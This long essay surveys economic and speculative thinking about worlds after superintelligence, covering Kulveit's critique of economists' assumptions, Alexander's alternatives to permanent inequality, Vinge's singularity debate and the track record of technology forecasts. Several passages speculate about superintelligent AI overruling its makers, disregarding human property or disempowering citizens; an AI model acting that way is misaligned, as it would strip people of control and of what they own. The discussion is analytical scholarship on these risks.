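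Property depends on enforcement. Owning something often means that a state or a company has recorded your ownership in a database, and the record matters because the state will back it with force. Colonial and despotic governments have ignored such records when it suited them. An economist who takes property for granted is therefore implicitly predicting who will hold power.

Firms depend on transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing the contract. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because it is sometimes cheaper to give instructions to employees than to buy each task on the market. AI could make both cheaper. The imagined company with 400 AI agents might dissolve into 400 separate traders if contracts became almost free, or the company might absorb its whole industry if management did. Kulveit doesn't predict which will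 happen, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet.

Markets depend on countable agents. If a million copies of one AI model sell legal advice on behalf of a thousand companies, it is unclear whether they are a million competitors, a thousand or one. The copies might set the same price without communicating, because they all reason the same way. Economists would also have to decide whether AI is capital, since people can build and own it, or labour, since it acts and learns.

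Economic models also assume that consumers have fairly stable preferences of their own. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change her preferences, often just by explaining something or showing her something new. AI systems with their own goals might also become consumers, and a growing economy could then produce mostly for them.

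Comparative advantage depends on workers that nobody can copy. Suppose an AI lawyer can write 100 contracts or 1,000 letters a day, and a human lawyer can write one contract or 50 letters. If there were only one AI lawyer, it would do best to write contracts and leave letters to the human. But if anyone can run another copy for $1 a day, 1,000 letters cost $1 and the human's 50 letters are worth five cents. Explaining to the human what the letters should say would probably cost an employer more than that.

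These objections weaken some arguments more than others. Restrepo already rejects the usual appeal to comparative advantage, because when one trading partner is enormous, it produces both goods and sets their prices, which the small partner has to accept. The prediction of a falling labour share also still holds if AI systems own property or consume things. Kulveit's point about enforcement is a much more serious problem for Trammell and Patel, because the heirs in their argument need somebody to protect their great fortunes for generations.

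Kulveit's other main example is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which predicts that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a weaker example of ignoring a premise, because Acemoglu did not suppose that AGI would arrive in that time. Kulveit could fairly criticise people who use the estimate to describe a world with AGI.

### Ten assumptions at 60%

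Kulveit illustrates how quickly uncertainty about such assumptions compounds. Suppose an analysis relies on ten of them, each with a 60% chance of being right, and an error in any one could reverse the result. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Like Marcus's figure for *AI 2027*, this one is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and assumptions about property, courts, taxes and human control of AI probably aren't. If people keep control of AI, courts are more likely to keep working, and if courts keep working, owners are more likely to keep their property. Suppose the first assumption has a 60% chance of being right and each of the other nine has a 90% chance given those before it. The chance that all ten are right is then 23%. If the other nine were certain to be right whenever the first was, it would be 60%.

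Assumptions can also conflict. For instance, an analysis that needs both cheap copies of AI workers and wages protected by comparative advantage may have almost no chance of being right. If ten assumptions are each 60% likely, the probability that all of them are true can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 60%. This makes the calculation more useful as a reason to list assumptions than as an estimate of how often economists are wrong.

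The conclusion could also come true for a different reason. For example, wages might collapse because governments ban human drivers and surgeons as too dangerous.

### Alexander's alternatives to permanent inequality

Scott Alexander replied to Laine in January 2025 in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The title comes from a remark he attributes to the literary critic Fredric Jameson, that it is "easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism". The students in Budapest fit this description quite well, since they could easily picture a war with robots but hardly changed how society was organised. But the remark is about what people find easy to imagine, and capitalism could be likely to last even if its end is hard to imagine.

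Alexander summarises the case for permanent inequality as follows. After AGI nobody can get rich by working or by founding a company. Everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return on their investments. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, and the richest families stay the richest forever. (Trammell and Patel, who expect the rich to earn higher returns, predict something even more unequal.)

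Alexander gives eight ways this could fail to happen. For example, AI might kill everyone. Superintelligent AI might redistribute wealth according to its own moral judgement, though Alexander doubts that companies or governments would build AI that could overrule them. Governments might tax large fortunes until they shrank, which Alexander considers fairly likely, because voters would have less reason to tolerate plutocrats once the economy no longer needed them. Rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children.

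Among the stranger possibilities, settlers could found more equal societies around other stars, since the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, far more than Earth's roughly 3,000 billionaires. Money might buy almost nothing except prestige, or people might live in virtual worlds where anyone could be the richest person.

Finally, the largest gap might be between generations. Suppose the state pays everyone $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the first payment will have $25 million after one year, while a friend who spent it all will have only the next $50,000. After a thousand years, even the poorest people alive at the start could be far richer than people born later, who would hardly notice the difference between today's billionaires and everyone else.

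Most of these alternatives keep much of the present economy. The thrifty investor still receives dollars from a government and earns a return that nobody confiscates. Listing eight alternatives can also make them seem more likely than they are, just as listing ways jobs could disappear can make job loss seem more likely. Alexander admits that they are "weird unprovable sci-fi scenarios" and claims only that they make permanent inequality less convincing. A year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander called rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and plenty for everyone.

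*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the more radical claim that expecting property rights to survive superintelligence shows "a huge lack of imagination". The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but the Spanish had more power and took it. Similarly, it argues, a superintelligent AI would have no reason to respect ownership records in human databases. Even if AI systems recognised each other's property, they might not recognise people's, just as people have contracts with each other but not with dogs.

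Alexander replied in the comments that AI might instead follow a written specification that includes obeying the law, as AI companies already try to make it do. Governments and money could then continue, partly because rich and powerful people would want them to and partly because technology would change too fast for anyone to have time to replace them. Alexander offers this as one possibility among many, and it depends on whether companies can build superintelligent AI that obeys them, which economics can't settle.

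### What states rest on

If property needs an enforcer, most of these arguments also depend on the state surviving. States now rely on their people for almost everything. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police officers carry out orders, and officials keep records and make decisions. All of them can refuse, and a government falls if enough of them do.

Laine argues that modern states treat people well in large part because they depend on them. A state that wants to be rich and powerful needs educated workers, and a middle class that can buy what they make. A feudal lord needed only peasants who could grow food, and had little reason to teach them to read. If AI did the work, governments would again have less reason to invest in people, and would no longer have to fear strikes.

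AI would also affect how states raise money and use force. Korinek notes that the tax system relies on wages, so governments would have to tax something else. A ruler with robot soldiers could enforce orders that human soldiers would refuse. A co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that AI would replace people in the economy, the security forces and the bureaucracy at roughly the same time. If so, citizens couldn't rely on one kind of influence to make up for losing another.

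These arguments don't imply that states would disappear. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil, and it is still a state. Laine's best case resembles "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. The more immediate question is whether governments would keep serving people they no longer needed. Even if today's flags and parliaments survived until 2100, a picture of that world that included them could still be wrong about who was in charge.

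Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, because people can have power through their ability to cause damage as well as through being useful. They suggest that societies could give citizens enough ability to cause damage that they can demand a say, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a weapon such as an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines. A government might also want fewer citizens if they were dangerous.

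Relations between states could change even if every state survived. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a return of 5% a year, and in less than a year at 100%. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including the open ocean and outer space. The country that attracted the most capital might soon have a larger economy than all the others combined.

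There are still good reasons to expect states to last for some time. They already have armies and courts, and they can regulate AI companies while those companies are weaker than states. If several companies have similar AI, it may be that none could overthrow a government that the others support. Most data centres and power stations stand on some country's territory. AI that obeyed the law would be obeying the laws of existing states. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that a government could simply ask companies to write into their specifications that AI should obey the government over the company if the two conflict.

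### Simplification and bias

An economic model isolates one effect by holding most other things fixed. If Restrepo had let ownership, government and human nature all change at once, nobody could tell which of them had lowered the labour share. An economist can assume secure property without predicting that property will be secure, just as a physicist can ignore air resistance when calculating the path of a ball.

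Bias enters when someone mistakes a model's fixed assumptions for predictions. Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if Thomas Piketty's account of inequality applies after AGI, but they write in their subtitle that Piketty is "probably right about the future." Readers who remember only the subtitle will expect inherited wealth to dominate the next century and miss the condition that courts and police must still protect it. Kulveit recommends either studying a narrow question and marking clearly where the answer applies, or trying to include everything that could reverse that answer.

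Kulveit also suspects that economists often start with an intuition and then choose assumptions that lead to it. If so, the mathematics supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because someone with a different intuition could have built a different model. Economists who expect upheaval could be choosing their assumptions this way too.

Standard economic methods can also produce unfamiliar futures. Cunningham argues that ordinary growth models give extraordinary results once AGI is included as labour. Even slow adoption may not prevent this. Suppose AGI lets the economy's potential output double every year, but actual output closes only 3.4% of the gap each year, a rate that would take 20 years to halve a fixed gap. Output would still grow by about 3% in the first year, 10% in the second and 55% in the fifth, because the gap keeps getting larger. The economists who forecast growth of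 3.5% a year with very capable AI, on the grounds that technologies take decades to spread, would need to identify a stronger obstacle than adoption this slow. They could reasonably doubt that potential output would double every year, but that is a disagreement about the model's inputs.

The economics profession may still discourage unfamiliar assumptions. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who works on growth, commented under Kulveit's essay that "reviewers hate unfamiliar setups" and that journal editors prefer to avoid risk. He added that small changes to established models are much easier to publish, but that the results may be irrelevant or misleading.

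In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec describes trying to publish a paper with Klaus Prettner on economic growth and the risk that AI causes human extinction. Seven journals rejected it without sending it to reviewers. One of them, *Futures*, said the topic was outside its scope, although it describes itself as a journal for the study of futures. An eighth journal sent the paper out for review, and a reviewer objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to measure a probability.

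Researchers are not neutral about why their own papers were rejected, and journals may have had other reasons for turning this one down. Another researcher replied that, after many rejections, they had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI. Growiec also mentions exceptions, including an invited volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the American organisation that Restrepo wrote *We Won't be Missed* for, as part of a conference volume. A better test would be to send journals pairs of papers that differ only in whether, say, AI systems can own property, and compare how many of each they accept.

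## The argument that worlds after superintelligence cannot be depicted

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge sold one of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that scientists have linked to a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, in which a human gets the same advantage, but he tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor who had wanted Asimov's humans to prove superior to aliens. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

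Vinge told this story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). *Vinge law*, a page on the website GreaterWrong, reprints the passage. He took the letter partly as practical advice to keep superhuman characters offstage or in disguise. He also concluded that writers would have the same trouble with any intelligence greater than their own, and that once such intelligences exist, "the world will pass beyond our understanding."

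Campbell had rejected a story about one character, but Vinge's claim was about the whole future. He named it the technological singularity on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared the creation of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole. He suggested that anyone writing a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

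Vinge (1993) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium. He described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate seriously increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future".

This argument gave people a reason to look down on familiar futures. *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Vinge in Reason, describes Asimov's *Foundation* and Herbert's *Dune* as stories about people more or less like us in the distant future, and says that such visions had begun to look "increasingly myopic and parochial". It adds that many leading authors were unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead. Vinge said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

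### Vinge's own guesses

Yet Vinge's 1993 essay contains several guesses about life after superintelligence. Minds can copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, so a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem. Some minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger ones, perhaps only processing signals. In the most benign version, the new minds might let unaltered humans feel like the masters of godlike slaves. People who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

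Vinge also distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs from us in kind. He doubts that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. He thinks many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak form. If so, they show the bias toward the familiar in a very simple way, because the author has just sped up the only kind of mind they know. But Vinge also says that thinking about strong superhumanity can give us our "best guesses" about the world after the singularity, which implies that we can know something about that world, since otherwise no guess would be better than any other.

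The essay also compares the singularity to an avalanche, which people may be able to start in a less harmful way. Vinge admits that the right push may not be clear. But choosing between pushes makes sense only if we can know something about where each one leads. Forethought makes the same assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists issues that people should prepare for, such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

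Even the black hole comparison allows some knowledge of worlds after superintelligence. In a later interview with *Lightspeed*, Vernor Vinge explained that only a few types of information can get out of a black hole. In standard physics, an outside observer can measure its mass, electric charge and spin.

### From greater minds to an unknowable world

Vinge argued mostly by analogy. Yudkowsky (2007) set out the reasoning more explicitly and called this school of thought "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see. Its argument is roughly as follows.

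1. After superintelligence, minds greater than ours make the choices that shape the world.
2. Nobody can predict the choices of a greater mind without being at least as intelligent.
3. We are less intelligent, so we can't predict those choices.
4. If we can't predict the choices that shape a world, we can't predict the world.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the modest claim that the future will be "weirder by far than most science fiction" from the strong claim that it is "absolutely unpredictable". Only the strong claim depends on this argument.

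In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. A beginner at chess can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and still lose every game. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance.

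The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from unpredictable choices to an unpredictable world. We can often predict a result without predicting the actions that bring it about. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can't predict where the surgeon will cut, but can be fairly sure that the operation will remove their appendix.

Yampolskiy also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on simple computer models whose exact behaviour can only be found by running them. They found that some of these models are still predictable in broad outline. Whether people will still earn wages is a question about broad outline, more like asking for the pressure of a gas than for the path of one molecule. This result is encouraging, but even fairly broad features of some systems can't be predicted, such as whether it will rain in Budapest a year from today.

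Predicting a world is also different from understanding it. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge says that if Mark Twain came to the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Twain could not have predicted most of it. If we are like Twain, an author could still depict a world after superintelligence, by luck or hard work, and readers could follow it. Even a correct description would be useless to us if we are like the goldfish. The argument about prediction doesn't establish whether we could understand such a world.

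Campbell's verdict is more convincing for characters than for worlds. *Vinge law* gives Yudkowsky's version, that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. But authors can partly get around this limit. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, which makes faster thinking easier to depict than deeper thinking.

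### Predicting the winner but not the moves

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't do this. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game against an ordinary player much better than its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives that name to the odd state of being less sure what a more intelligent agent will do but more sure of the outcome.

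Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves on every turn, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Your chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in 10⁵², but you can still be almost certain that you will lose. Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to your own probabilities. You would forecast the same next move for both programs, yet you would expect to beat RandomBlue. If you knew more chess and thought a move unlikely, seeing Deep Blue make it would worry you, because it had probably found something you missed. The same move from RandomBlue would probably be a blunder. So you forecast the result from what you know about Deep Blue's goal and ability, not from predictions of its moves.

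This reply depends on knowing the goal. Chess has rules that define winning, and IBM built Deep Blue to win. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* says that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them. Nick Bostrom took this idea much further in a 1998 comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He suggested working out what the most influential people would value when they created superintelligence. The world would then probably settle into a state containing as much of one of those values as possible. His prediction assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

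Societies are much harder to predict than chess games, partly because they contain many agents. If Deep Blue plays a copy of itself, we know that both players want to win and are equally skilled, but not which will win. A world with thousands of superintelligences could be unpredictable for the same reason. It might end up in a state that none of them wanted, just as countries that all want security can end up in an arms race.

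We also can't predict most of a society from an AI's goal. If we know that White will win a chess game, we know that Black's king is doomed, but not where the other pieces will stand. Most details of a society are like those other pieces. If we knew that an AI would end all disease, we could predict that people would be healthy, but not whether they would live in families, hold elections or pay for their treatment. Some goals are also too vague to help, such as Yampolskiy's example of "make the world better", which could describe almost any future that its author likes.

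We can infer some things without knowing an agent's goals. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Even without knowing what the electricity was for, we could guess that the cables carry it efficiently and that somebody very capable designed them. Many different goals require energy, so a superintelligence would probably want a lot of it. From this we can infer something about its power stations, but very little about whether people would still have jobs.

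### The debate of 1998

In 1998 Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*, sought a proper examination of Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion on an email list that September.

Vinge noticed that the commentators' objections were unusual. Most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but the commentators most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

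Hanson himself criticised the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish doesn't understand us because it seems unable to think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, even if it takes them a while. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no cleverer than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition, because the rest of the mind would be sorting through vast amounts of information. Such a mind is fairly easy to imagine, and also fairly familiar, since it amounts to a person with much better hunches.

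Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many people who thought about the future, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge didn't quite do that, but replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the change came gradually, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".

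Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is much weaker than the claim of an opaque wall, because something less understandable can still be partly understood.

Hanson found it hard to object to this wording, and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants might become over a billion years. But Vinge seemed to expect a comparable change within a few decades, most of it in the few years after superhuman AI appeared. Hanson wanted an argument for that speed and didn't get one that satisfied him. On 16 September, after Vinge had written that the form of the posthuman environment was "not at all specified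 or restricted", Hanson gave up on a focused discussion. He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans.

The commentators' doubts about unknowability are weak evidence of wider opinion, because Hanson chose whom to invite and 21 of the people he invited sent no comment, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. Vinge's retreat from the strong claim is more informative, since he had more reason than anyone to defend it.

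The dispute about timing also matters to anyone who depicts a particular year. In notes written in 2003 for a reprint of his essay, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguishes a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. With a soft takeoff, an author could set a story 20 years after AGI and still be on the near side of the wall. With a hard one, the author might have only a few weeks. (Vinge originally said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought this reasonable.)

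### Constraints on any mind

Some limits would apply to a superintelligence whatever it wanted. In the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities, and Yampolskiy includes his comment among the replies to Vinge. Nothing we know of can send a signal faster than light. In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human keepers. To that mind, a message sent at light speed from London to New York would seem to take about five hours, and one to Mars at its closest would seem to take nearly six years. Such minds would have a reason to stay close together, as Hanson's fast-running ems do.

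Physics also limits growth. If humanity's energy use of about 20 trillion watts doubled every year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun after 44 years. After a century it would equal the output of tens of quadrillions of Suns, but light could reach only tens of thousands of stars in that time. A scenario in which energy use doubles every year for a century is therefore impossible under known physics, but one in which the economy doubles every year might be possible if people or machines kept finding ways to get more value from each unit of energy.

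Known physics may be incomplete. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, and that we have no special reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that nobody, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

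Selection is another constraint. If many kinds of mind can copy themselves and compete for resources, the kinds that spread best will become the most common. Even if only one kind in a hundred wanted to settle other stars, most of the minds around other stars would eventually be of that kind. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and selection is one reason to take this prediction seriously.

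But selection can produce very different worlds. Vinge attached to his replies an essay he had written in 1996 for a British science fiction convention. Bacteria compete too, he writes, though people tend to associate evolution with animals killing each other. Bacteria pass genes between very different types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Corporations also compete, and a failed company's knowledge can survive it. Vinge imagines a posthuman network of billions of minds that join together for a hard problem and then split up again, perhaps into minds of human size. Although he thought posthumans would be beyond human knowledge, he took one of his two models from business. Wolves, bacteria and companies have all faced competition, so we can't infer from competition alone which of them posthuman life would resemble. If a single AI controlled all copying, it could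 stop selection.

Scarcity would probably remain as well. However much energy a mind had, it could think of more uses for it, and would have to forgo some of them. Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of several independent agents if they competed. But scarcity doesn't imply money or markets. Parents divide a cake between their children, an army rations fuel, and a runner's body sends less blood to the stomach and more to the legs. A superintelligence could also allocate everything without prices.

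From these constraints we can infer something about delays, energy and growth, but almost nothing about daily life. For example, the laws of physics allow both a future in which people have jobs, as George Jetson does, and one in which nobody does.

### What follows for familiar and strange pictures

If the event horizon thesis is right, an author can't be confident that people will still have mortgages after superintelligence, or that everyone will merge into a single mind. Both are equally strong claims about what greater minds will choose, even though the second may look more open-minded. The same is true of predictions of swarms of machines around the Sun or simulated paradises.

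Not knowing what will change doesn't justify assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. If someone shuffles a pack of cards out of sight, the cards could still be in their old order, but we have no reason to think that order more likely than any other. The present is likewise only one of a great many possible arrangements of society.

People would have built the first machines and might have given them human purposes, so the world after superintelligence would not be random. A familiar feature could well survive, but an author who expects it to needs to say what would preserve it. For example, Scott Alexander's suggestion that governments could last because AI obeys the law depends on knowing something about the machines' goals, which is impossible if the world after superintelligence is completely unknowable.

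The thesis also limits what critics of familiar pictures can claim. If nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody can know that a familiar picture of it is unlikely. Critics can still ask whether a picture fits its own premises and whether judgments of its probability obey the conjunction rule, because neither test requires knowing what would happen instead.

Vinge's weaker claim, that progress would become less understandable, gives writers more useful guidance. They can be fairly confident that a superintelligence would use a lot of energy, less confident about who would own the power stations, and much less confident about how people would spend their days. They can also describe several different worlds without claiming that any one of them will happen. Vinge did this in 1998, and warned readers at the start that his scenarios were not consistent with each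 other.

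## The record of past forecasts: too little change or too much

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel check how many had arrived. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight people with scientific backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

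About 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The best-rated included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were judged correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, which might mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance of happening. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a chance of more than 83%.

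Every item on the list was an innovation, so every wrong item predicted a change that didn't happen. The list leaves out the changes that Kahn and Wiener failed to imagine, so a low score doesn't show that they expected too much change overall.

### How often forecasts came true

In *Megamistakes* (1989), the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed hundreds of forecasts about new technologies and markets. Only about 20% were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. In an earlier study, Schnaars and Conrad Berenson had found that fewer than one in four of the forecasts they examined came true. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* quotes their explanation that many forecasters were "enamored of the underlying technologies" and neglected the people who would have to buy them.

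*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports by governments, the United Nations and research organisations. A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Overall, 35% of the forecasts succeeded, and those about the economy did worst, at 18%.

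Mullins estimated that random guessing would have scored 21%, and concluded that every forecasting method beat it. But the statistical test could only identify methods that did worse than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion scored 17%, which was too close to 21% for the test to identify them as worse, but this does not show that they were better.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who weren't famous for their forecasts. He asked the research group Arb to score the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Luu's *Futurist predictions* instead assessed well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. None of those whose predictions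 were concrete enough to score got more than 10% right.

| Forecasts | Who scored them | Number scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | Albright's panel | 100 | about 45% |
| 16 long-range reports | Mullins | 435 | 35% |
| New technologies and markets | Schnaars | hundreds | about 20% |
| Isaac Asimov | Arb | 52 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb | 277 | 47% |
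| Robert Heinlein | Arb | 60 | 32% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 59 | 7% |

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Admirers of Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to keep accelerating, have credited him with 86% accuracy. Luu checked the list of predictions behind that figure and got 7%. Near misses explain little of the gap, because the 86% consists of 115 predictions marked simply correct and only 12 marked as off by a year or two, out of 147. Near misses matter more for Arb's figures in the table, which leave out predictions that its scorers found ambiguous or nearly right. If those counted as wrong, Clarke would fall from 47% to 40% and Asimov from 44% to 35%. Lenient marking can raise scores. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right.

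Some forecasts are so vague that it is unclear what would make them true. In 1964, experts surveyed by RAND predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins's team pointed out that the bazooka, which fits this description, dates from 1942. The experts presumably meant something else, but the team had to guess what.

Forecasts that people still remember are a biased sample. Luu observes that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise. Luu's comparison group of better forecasters has a similar weakness, because Luu chose them from memory. Karnofsky avoided this by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction and using whichever names came up.

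Hindsight also makes it hard to tell an impressive forecast from an easy one. Arb's scorers rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, but did so decades later, knowing what had happened. Muehlhauser notes that no one seems to have asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's innovations were. Without that baseline, we can't say whether 45% was a good result.

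Whether a forecast counts as a failure also depends on when it is scored. One of the failures Schnaars cited was AT&T's picture telephone. In his account, reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a 1969 study predicted that the United States would have three million of them by 1985. Schnaars concluded that the phone had failed because people had little need to see each other during ordinary calls. Video calls are now common, so the 1969 forecasters were decades too early, but they had a better idea of what people would eventually do than Schnaars did in 1989.

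*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a 2014 review, argues that such timing errors would ruin a company but matter much less to someone picturing the distant future. The distinction is reasonable, but it can excuse almost any failed forecast. Someone who still expects human hibernation could say that Kahn and Wiener were merely early in forecasting it. A failed forecast should be counted as early only if what it predicted has since happened or there is good reason to expect it.

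### Which way the errors lean

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, examined whether Kahn and Wiener's mistakes lay in predicting too much change or too little. Someone in 1966 who projected forward past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the only large area Kay found in which they would have expected too little. The futurists in Luu's review also mostly expected too much change. Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

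Mullins found that events were equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted. But this comparison leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because the events they predicted never happened and so have no date. Most of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey. Only 19 of the 58 that Mullins analysed ever came true, on average about six years earlier than predicted.

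A fairer test would include predictions that things would stay the same. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions of change with their predictions of no change. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and neither kind was more accurate than the other. This counts against treating continuity as the safer guess. However, electricity, cars, aeroplanes and radio spread during those years, so predictions of no change might do better when technology changes more slowly.

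### Whether the errors differ by domain

The journalist Tom Vanderbilt argues in *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (Nautilus, 2015) that people expect too much change in technology and too little in culture. For example, a 1960s film about the office of the future correctly showed something like fax machines but had no women in the office. Pictures from the 1950s showed families playing board games in self-driving cars, while Vanderbilt suspects that passengers in real ones will work.

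Vanderbilt draws on *The Shock of the Old* by the historian David Edgerton, who thinks that people pay too much attention to inventions and too little to the technology in common use. Edgerton writes that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V2 rocket did. He also points out that the world got more power from coal around 2000 than in 1900. Coal's share had still fallen, because total energy use had grown even faster. On this view, a forecaster who fills a city with flying cars has probably overlooked older technology, such as bicycles, that people will still use.

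Arb's scores allow a rough test of whether forecasts about society are harder. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the total gives the following results.

| Author | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
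| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

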